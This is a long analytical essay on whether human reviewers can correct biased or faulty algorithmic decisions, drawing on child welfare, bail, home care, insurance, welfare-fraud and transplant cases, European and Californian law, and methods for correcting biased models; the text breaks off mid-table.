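In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score to help workers decide which child welfare reports to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will be the subject of another report or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

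The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, often by recording a zero where the files contained something else. As a result, workers had seen some wrong scores. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study overrides of advice that the researchers knew was wrong. They recalculated the correct scores and compared cases with similar displayed scores. If workers had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have investigated those cases at the same rate, whether the scores were right or wrong.

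When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of cases in which the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the underestimated cases that workers investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked "mandatory" and 57% of those that should not have had the mark.

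These workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases that deserved the mark, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

The result does not show that anyone recognised a faulty score. The workers could still hear the caller's account and read the family's records, which the fault had not affected, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. A worwho relied heavily on those records would have made better decisions than the tool recommended, even without suspecting an error. This matters to an organisation that plans to take away the records or hire people who have only ever worked with the score.

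#### Unequal scores in the same county

In the same county, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied scores that rate one group as riskier, which is a different fault from a zero in the wrong place. After the county sent them better data, they repeated their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected share of children the county investigated, and the share it would have investigated if it had automatically followed every high score. It leaves out cases in which workers had no choice.

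| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. The first row shows that the gap hardly changed after workers began using the tool. This suggests that they kept the tool from adding a disparity but did little to reduce the one that already existed.

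The simulated rule would also have led to more investigations overall, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the tool. But a stricter rule would probably not have improved the result. If the county had investigated only the cases marked "mandatory", the rates would have been 32.5% and 20.8%, which is still a gap of nearly 12 points and a higher ratio.

The figures do not show whether the smaller gap was the right one, because nobody recorded how many children of each race needed an investigation. Stapleton and colleagues originally found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They also point out that the workers and the tool are meant to predict different things.

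#### A randomised trial

Both Allegheny studies look back at one county's staff over overlapping periods, so they are not independent. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026) has a stronger design, a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another county. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score only for randomly chosen families. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

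Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer subsequent hospital admissions for injuries, although that figure on its own falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). Teams with the score did not investigate more families in total or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have used the score as one fact among several. Their discussion notes suggest that it drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances. In simulations, teams with the score did better than a rule that followed the score automatically, and they investigated fewer Hispanic and low-income children than the rule would have.

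In this trial, the score may also have corrected a human bias. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The effect is very large, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in later harm to children also shrank by half or more, but the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how a software command handled their data.

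### Judges who departed from risk scores

Evidence from criminal courts is less encouraging. When American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they often see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

#### Advice as protection from blame

Kentucky had given judges such risk ratings for decades. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to demand bail money from defendants rated low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rating. Defendants with 13 points were rated moderate risk and those with 14 high risk, so after the change, very similar defendants received different recommendations. Defendants with these scores had also received different ratings before the change, which allowed Albright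 to subtract the effect of the rating.

Some judges may have started looking at the ratings only when the law required it. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to release defendants near the threshold without requiring bail money.

The reason is probably blame. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of the study, people can see a judge's mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but not if the judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame for a bad result with the legislature. A recruiter who follows a hiring program may feel similarly protected, and that protection would be just as strong if the program were biased.

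After the law, judges still overrode the state's advice against money bail in more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases. The share of these cases in which they required no money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. An American Constitution Society (2018) brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

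De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Albright, which found that the racial gap in Kentucky grew after the change, for two reasons. Judges in counties with a larger White population followed the lenient advice more often, so White defendants benefited more from it. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones. This selective reliance could widen the gap even if the risk score itself stayed the same.

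#### Judges compared with the algorithm

A judge who overrides a score may know something important that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether such overrides improve decisions, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large East Coast city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

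Selective labels make these overrides hard to evaluate, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so every judge saw similar defendants but some released many more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as each judge did.

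About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released defendants at random. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had detained nobody.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so a manager could not have identified them by their override rates. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested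 for a serious violent crime.

Angelova and colleagues also compared White and non-White defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. About a third of the judges released the two groups at more similar rates than the algorithm would have. The more accurate judges tended to be in that third, so accuracy and equal treatment did not conflict in this court. However, the measure of misconduct includes new arrests. These depend partly on where the police patrol, and counting them favors an algorithm trained to predict arrests.

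#### Why the workers may have done better

Both the hotline social workers and the judges had information that the score lacked, so having extra information is not enough. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. The social workers had a caller's fresh allegation to consider and could search the family's records. In the randomised trial, they also had to discuss each family with colleagues. Grimon and Mills think that both the extra information and the discussion may have been crucial, and the score reduced disparities more in larger teams.

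Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers evaluated decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what defendants later did. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared workers' decisions with a corrected version of the same score, which is an easier test because a worker could pass it without outperforming a tool that worked correctly.

### Whether explanations help people override the right cases

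An organisation might hope to improve its reviewers' overrides by explaining each recommendation to them. To judge whether this works, it has to count both the good and the bad recommendations that reviewers reject.

Suppose a program gives the wrong recommendation in 20 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a recruiter overrides 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 80 right ones, and so makes 80 correct decisions. The employer then adds explanations that make the recruiter more suspicious of all the program's recommendations. The recruiter now overrides 14 of the wrong recommendations but also 26 of the right ones, and makes only 68 correct decisions. The explanations would look like a success to someone who counted only how many wrong recommendations were overridden.

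An explanation is most likely to help when it reveals a fault the reader can recognise. A recruiter can question a penalty for a long commute, but a doctor who is shown a patient's low spending may mistake it for good health and trust the risk score more.

Research on whether explanations help has produced mixed results. Wilson and colleagues review several experiments, including one by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl from 2024, and conclude that explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance and that the effect often depends on the type of explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not whether its output was correct. In an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, a researcher describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving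 an explanation of the algorithm and using it for several rounds.

The European experiment had a similar result. The discriminatory system's explanations plainly showed minus signs beside the word "female", but participants still followed it as often as the fair one. The experiment had no comparison group that saw only the overall grades, so it can't show whether the explanations reduced the system's influence a little, increased it or had no effect.

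The Allegheny workers, who corrected many wrong scores, saw only the scores and none of the facts behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two ways that showing those facts might have changed the outcome. Workers might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault much sooner. Or they might have trusted the summary, stopped checking the original records, and missed more of the children whose risk the score had understated.

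## Giving reviewers the power to override

The Allegheny workers who corrected wrong scores had family records that the software fault had not affected, and supervisors who could approve a departure from the score. Without those records and supervisors, they could have done little about the errors. An organisation that relies on human review therefore has to design that review, as it would any other part of the system.

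### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can reliably improve on a recommendation only with information that the program lacks. In the hiring example, an applicant with a long commute might tell the recruiter that she is about to move closer. A recruiter who sees only the program's inputs can weigh them differently but has no new facts.

The reviewer also needs the authority to make a change final and enough time to find reasons to change a decision. Someone who has to check 300 files in a 7.5-hour working day has 90 seconds for each.

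Even a small penalty for overriding can stop people from doing it. Suppose a wrong decision costs a reviewer 10 points in an annual appraisal, and every override costs *h* points because of the paperwork or a manager's displeasure. Let *q* be the probability, in the reviewer's view, that a recommendation is wrong. Accepting the recommendation costs 10*q* points on average, and overriding it costs 10(1 − *q*) + *h*. A reviewer who wants to keep the points will override only if

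*q* > (10 + *h*) / 20.

With no penalty for overriding, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. With a penalty of 5 points, the reviewer must be more than 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong. With a penalty of 10, the reviewer gains nothing by overriding even a recommendation that is certainly wrong. Shared blame has a similar effect, because the reviewer loses less by accepting a wrong recommendation.

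Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) summarises an online experiment by Walter and two colleagues. Explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. Feedback can be one-sided if the employer learns only about the applicants it interviews, a problem known as selective labels, unless it also interviews a random sample of those it rejected.

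The next table lists signs in an organisation's records that each condition might be missing. Each sign also has a more innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate further.

| What the reviewer lacks | Sign in the override records | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overrides hit right and wrong recommendations equally often | Reviewers have the facts but ignore them |
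| Authority | Many requests to override, few completed | The requests are poor |
| Time | Approvals within seconds, and fewer overrides on busy days | Busy days bring easier cases |
| Protection from penalty | Overrides drop when managers set a target, or go only in the direction that nobody blames | The program errs in only one direction |
| Feedback | Experienced reviewers do no better than new ones | The program changes too often to learn from |

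The organisation can see some of these signs only if it records refused requests and the time spent on each file, as well as completed overrides.

### Two offices with the same override rate

A low override rate might mean that the program is good, or that its reviewers can't or won't override its mistakes. In the following invented example, reviewers in two offices each check 1,000 recommendations. Every decision is yes or no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

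| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 6 of 960 (0.6%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| **Override rate** | 3% | 3% |
| **Wrong decisions without review** | 40 | 200 |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | 22 | 218 |

Review nearly halves the number of mistakes in the first office and adds 18 in the second. The override rate is the same because it mixes three quantities. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and *f* the share of right ones that they override, then

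override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

We can't determine three unknowns from the override rate alone. A high rate is as ambiguous as a low one, since the judges who often overrode their algorithm mostly did worse than the algorithm.

### How to tell the offices apart

**Blind second reviews** show how much the program's recommendation sways reviewers. The organisation draws a random sample of, say, 300 finished cases and gives each to a second reviewer, who sees the file but not the recommendation or the first decision. If the first reviewers agreed with the program in 97% of these cases and the blind reviewers agree with it in only 80% (margin of error about five points), the first reviewers were probably following the program. If the blind reviewers also agree with it in 97% of cases, a low override rate is much less worrying.

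Competent reviewers also disagree with each other, so some files should go to two reviewers working blind. If they agree only 82% of the time, the program differs from a reviewer about as often as a colleague would. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because a program trained on the staff's past decisions may reproduce their prejudices.

**Planted errors** measure *d* directly. The organisation takes closed files for which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. Airport security uses a similar method when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Someone outside the team keeps the list and makes sure that no planted decision takes effect. With 50 planted errors, the reviewers in Office 1 would catch about 30 and those in Office 2 only one or two. Closed files with correct recommendations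 give *f* in the same way, although estimating so small a share takes many more files. The organisation can then estimate how often the program is wrong:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

For Office 1 this gives (3% − 0.625%) / (60% − 0.625%), or 4%. For Office 2, *d* and *f* are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. Its reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their override rate contains no information about the program's errors.

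The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people resisted severe bias slightly and moderate bias hardly at all, so a test with only glaring errors would overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. The method also can't reveal a wrong objective, because each recommendation may look sensible to someone who accepts what the program is designed to predict.

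**Override rates by group** show whether reviewers correct mistakes evenly only when compared with the number of mistakes in each group. Suppose a hiring program rejects 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, including 50 wrongful rejections in group A and 100 in group B. A recruiter who corrects 60% of the mistakes in both groups will reverse 30 rejections in group A and 60 in group B. A recruiter who reverses 30 wrongful rejections in each group has equal override rates but corrects 60% of the mistakes in group A and only 30% in group B.

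An organisation can plant errors to test whether a reviewer catches them equally often in each group. With 50 wrongful rejections planted in each group, this recruiter would catch about 30 in one and 15 in the other. The gap of 30 percentage points has a 95% interval from 11 to 49, which is enough to establish a difference but not to measure it precisely. The organisation should count wrongful acceptances separately, since a reviewer may be strict with one group and lenient with another.

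### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas took this kind of discretion away from the nurses who assessed disabled people for home care. Nurses had previously decided how many hours of help each person needed. Under the new system they filled in a questionnaire, and an algorithm set the hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that one woman's weekly hours fell from 56 to 32. She had cerebral palsy, and the nurse who had just assessed her could not change the result.

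The algorithm also contained errors. Lecher reported that the software vendor had used a version that did not account for diabetes, and that faulty coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These errors became known through a lawsuit. A nurse with the power to override the algorithm might have caught some of them sooner, because a nurse in the room can see that someone needs help getting out of bed.

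The state's courts blocked the system because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change. They did not rule that the system discriminated. Its coding errors put people with particular conditions at a disadvantage, but the case is better evidence of wrong outputs than of bias against a protected group.

### The allegations about nH Predict

The algorithm nH Predict estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with records of six million others. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, patients and the estates of patients who have died allege that the company told staff to keep stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated.

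If that target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours of discretion over a 20-day prediction. If it applied to an average, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions depend on federal criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The plaintiffs also say that the tool has a 90% error rate, which does not follow from their evidence. They believe that more than 90% of appeals against denials succeed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The second figure comes from a study of a different type of insurance. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely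 to appeal. If the success rate for appeals is right, though, it does suggest that the company's own review let through many mistakes that a later reviewer could recognise.

The court has not yet decided whether any of this happened. It let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. The order also covers documents from the company's internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or data. That is sensible for this dispute because personnel records are better evidence than code of whether staff could safely disagree with the tool.

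The order also cites a Senate report from October 2024, which found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the tool's developer, naviHealth. The timing fits the allegations but does not show whether the tool, a change of policy or a different mix of patients caused the rise. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The surviving claims concern broken contracts, not whether one group of patients was disadvantaged compared with another.

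### Reviewers without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved bias against a group. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit claims to examine for fraud, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, describes a system that was instructed to pursue money for the state but not to protect the people it accused.

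The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in the risk model. The evidence about the reviewers comes mainly from Amnesty International, which reported in 2021 that an official examined the claims with the highest risk scores but was not told why the model had selected them.

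Such an official had the file and was formally responsible for the decision, but could not tell whether a high score reflected a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. The rules were also harsh. A family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so even a well-informed reviewer who followed the rules might have ruined people.

### An appeals panel for liver transplants

The United Kingdom's National Appeals Panel shows how an organisation can give reviewers the power to override. Since 2011, it has considered patients who don't meet the national criteria for the liver waiting list but whose doctors want to add them. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, but the centre making the appeal can't vote. An appeal needs four votes to be approved. The panel decides ordinary cases within five working days, and the centres have 12 hours to respond to the most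 urgent ones.

This design meets most of the conditions for effective override. Doctors can present facts that the criteria leave out, the panel's approval puts the patient on the list, and a group vote protects individual members from blame. The health service also records what happens to the patients afterwards.

The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128 of them (86%). Centres seem to bring only strong cases, about 15 a year, so the high approval rate does not show that the panel is a rubber stamp. The outcomes are better evidence. Of the 95 adults who received a transplant after a successful appeal, 98% survived for one year and 90% for five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for planned first transplants. The two groups of patients differ, so this does not prove that the panel chooses better than the criteria do, but its exceptions clearly did not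 waste organs. Nobody can say how many refusals were mistakes, because none of the 19 adults it turned down received a transplant through the appeal.

The panel's power is also limited because it decides who joins the list, not who comes first. Patients it approves still depend on the usual allocation rules, including the liver score that doctors reportedly can't override. Of the 118 adults it approved, 23 never received a transplant, and ten of those came off the list because they had become too ill. The same health service can therefore have a well-designed override for joining the list but none for the allocation that follows.

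### The right to human intervention in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

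An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to click "approve". Under guidance from European data protection authorities, such token review is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed another gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could point to its human reviewer, while the agency, which alone knew how the score worked, escaped the rule on automated decisions. The ruling makes it important to know how strongly reviewers rely on a score. Blind second reviews would be good evidence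 of this. A high rate of agreement alone would not be enough, because staff could have reached the same conclusions independently.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

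These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendments moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish standards on how to comply.

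In a law article on human oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find that the Act only partly supports its own aims for oversight. They criticise how it divides duties between developers and users, and its lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. The Act is also vague about several conditions a reviewer needs. It covers authority and training, but an employer could comply with the wording of Article 14 and still give a reviewer 90 seconds per file and no feedback.

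### What California signed and vetoed

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a law on software that helps employers discipline or dismiss workers. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. In 2025 he had vetoed an earlier version that, HR Dive reported, would also have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used such software.

The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the worker a written notice, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Once someone shows that a system helped make the decision, the employer has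 to prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), a call handler at the health company Kaiser Permanente who has a hoarse voice describes struggling with software that scores her empathy. The law might address this kind of problem. If her employer relied mainly on that score to discipline her, a person would now have to check it, for instance against a manager's evaluation.

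But the law does not cover hiring decisions, and it lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who confirms that the worker got a low empathy score could claim to have complied without listening to a call. The law also does not require a comparison between groups. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights or help enforce the law, but it does not explicitly protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate.

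Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given health workers this kind of protection. AB 2575 would have required clinics to tell staff that they could override decision-support software when their judgement or the standard of care required it, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575 Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The bill would also have banned retaliation. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to judge clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains. That is a fair objection to the choice of enforcer, but it doesn't justify leaving clinicians without the protection, because a medical board could settle such questions. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement.

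### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

In a 2022 article, the scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assume people have the ability to do this well, which people mostly lack. He argued that such policies can do harm by giving the public a false sense of security and helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a human will check it, then blame the human when it goes wrong.

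The evidence on reviewers partly supports him. People often follow biased advice, and they also overrule good advice. Walter cites research in which British police thought a facial recognition system was about three times as accurate as it was, and a study that found American judges would have jailed far fewer people, without endangering the public, if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations.

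Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons to let people override an algorithm, besides the hope that reviewers will correct bias. Unlike software, a person can be liable for a decision. A person can also consider circumstances missing from the algorithm's inputs. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student is caring for siblings at home.

The argument from context is stronger, and the nurses in Arkansas illustrate it well. But it supports review only by people who have time to learn the circumstances and authority to act on them. The argument from accountability can even strengthen Green's case, because a reviewer without real power to override is a convenient scapegoat. To address this danger, AB 2575 would also have limited a defendant's ability to escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software. Newsom's veto message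 did not discuss that provision.

Walter says that some researchers, including Green, want to abandon human oversight, but Green's proposal is less drastic. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Walter also wants oversight tested for every high-risk use. The simplest test compares the results of decisions with human review to the results the system would have produced alone. An organisation would also need to make this comparison for each group, since review could reduce the total number of mistakes and still widen a gap between groups.

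Selective labels make such a test hard to run, but planted errors and random samples can supply some of the missing answers.

If people fail the test, Walter would limit or prohibit their role. That would make sense in Office 2, where review added 18 wrong decisions, but it would leave the 200 that came from the program.

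## Changing the system and checking the result

Replacing a poor reviewer doesn't repair the program they reviewed. The table lists six main ways to correct the program, starting with changes that can remove a cause of bias, followed by changes that only limit its effects. The legal risks are those in the United States.

| Correction | Access needed | Cost | Legal risk | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
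| Change the target variable | Training data that include a better outcome | Low if the records exist, high if someone must collect them | Low | The new target has a bias of its own |
| Repair or reweight the data | Training data with each person's group | Low for reweighting, high for new data | Moderate, because the weights depend on group | The improvement disappears on new cases |
| Constrain the training | Training code and group data | Moderate | Higher, because training aims at a group result | One measure improves and another gets worse |
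| Choose another equally accurate model | The means to train and compare many models | Mostly computing and staff time | Fairly low, but disputed | The chosen model only looked better by chance |
| Adjust thresholds | Scores and group data | Low | Low for one common threshold, high for separate ones | The score keeps its fault |
| Withdraw the system | Authority to stop it | Staff to do the work instead | Low | The replacement is biased too |

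An employer that rents a program can often only change the threshold or stop using the program, and has to ask the vendor for any other change. Withdrawal is a last resort, but a harmful system shouldn't keep running during the search for a repair. In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations that cannot improve an algorithm to pause it until they find a solution, or to give it up.

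### When no better target exists

The target variable comes first because the other corrections leave it unchanged. If a hospital's algorithm predicts the wrong thing, making its predictions fairer helps little. Retraining the health score on a better target greatly changed which patients it selected, and changing the objective in a simulation reversed the gap in tax audits.

Sometimes the outcome a user wants to predict has not been recorded. A court may want to predict crimes, for example, but have records only of arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that removing an input can then improve predictions of the true outcome. In an invented example, two people have the same arrest record but live in areas with different levels of policing. The average person in the data commits ten offences in each period, and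 each person's future offending is halfway between their past offending and that average.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Past offences | 10 | 20 |
| Future offences | 10 | 15 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses area as an input will rate the person in the heavily policed area as riskier, although that person will commit fewer offences. A model without that input will give both people the same score, which is also wrong but at least doesn't reverse their order.

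The general rule is to drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the true one, or the reverse. The rule is difficult to apply because nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real data on 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate who went on to offend. An analyst therefore needs some independent knowledge of how the police work.

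### Reweighting and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose a city has 100 files on past investigations of applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of which found a problem, and 100 on applicants with non-Western nationalities, 60 of which did. To give both groups a rate of 50%, the developer counts each Western file with a problem as 50/40 = 1.25 files and each one without as 50/60 = 0.83. For non-Western files, those with a problem count as 0.83 and those without as 1.25. This is a sensible repair if investigators recorded problems too readily for non-Western applicants, but if the records were accurate, it trains the model on false rates.

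Amsterdam used this method on Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an unusually careful project. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, used 15 inputs that did not include sex, nationality or age, and chose a type of model that people can read. It also tested its own caseworkers for bias.

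An investigation can mean handing over bank statements or receiving a home visit, so Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of non-Dutch and 26% of Dutch applicants. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

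The next table shows which applicants each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Reweighting nearly removed that difference but made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

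In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model's biases reversed. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. One likely reason is that over half of the training files had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags. The reversed biases are harder to explain, because the city had reweighted the files only by nationality, and overcorrection does not directly explain why the gap between men and women reversed too.

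Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about −1 to 5 percentage points. A pilot of this size is too small to measure a moderate bias reliably, although it can reveal a large one.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. The decision was reasonable because the model had failed on efficiency as well as fairness. But the work went back to caseworkers whose process was biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check told reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

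### Constraining the training

A developer can also make fairness part of the training objective, for instance by having the software minimise

prediction error + *λ* × gap in selection rates,

where *λ* sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error of 20% and a gap of 9 percentage points, and another has an error of 21% and a gap of 5. With *λ* at 0.1, the totals are 20.9 and 21.5, so training favours the more accurate model. With *λ* at 0.5, they are 24.5 and 23.5, and training favours the one with the smaller gap.

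No calculation can determine the right value of *λ*, because it expresses how much accuracy the organisation is willing to give up. Training a model to equalise selection rates may also raise legal concerns, as Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) accept in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, although they otherwise favour efforts to reduce disparities.

### Why equally accurate models can differ in impact

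An employer may be able to narrow a gap without losing accuracy. In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 350 in group A and 300 in group B would do the job well. Each model selects 510 people.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
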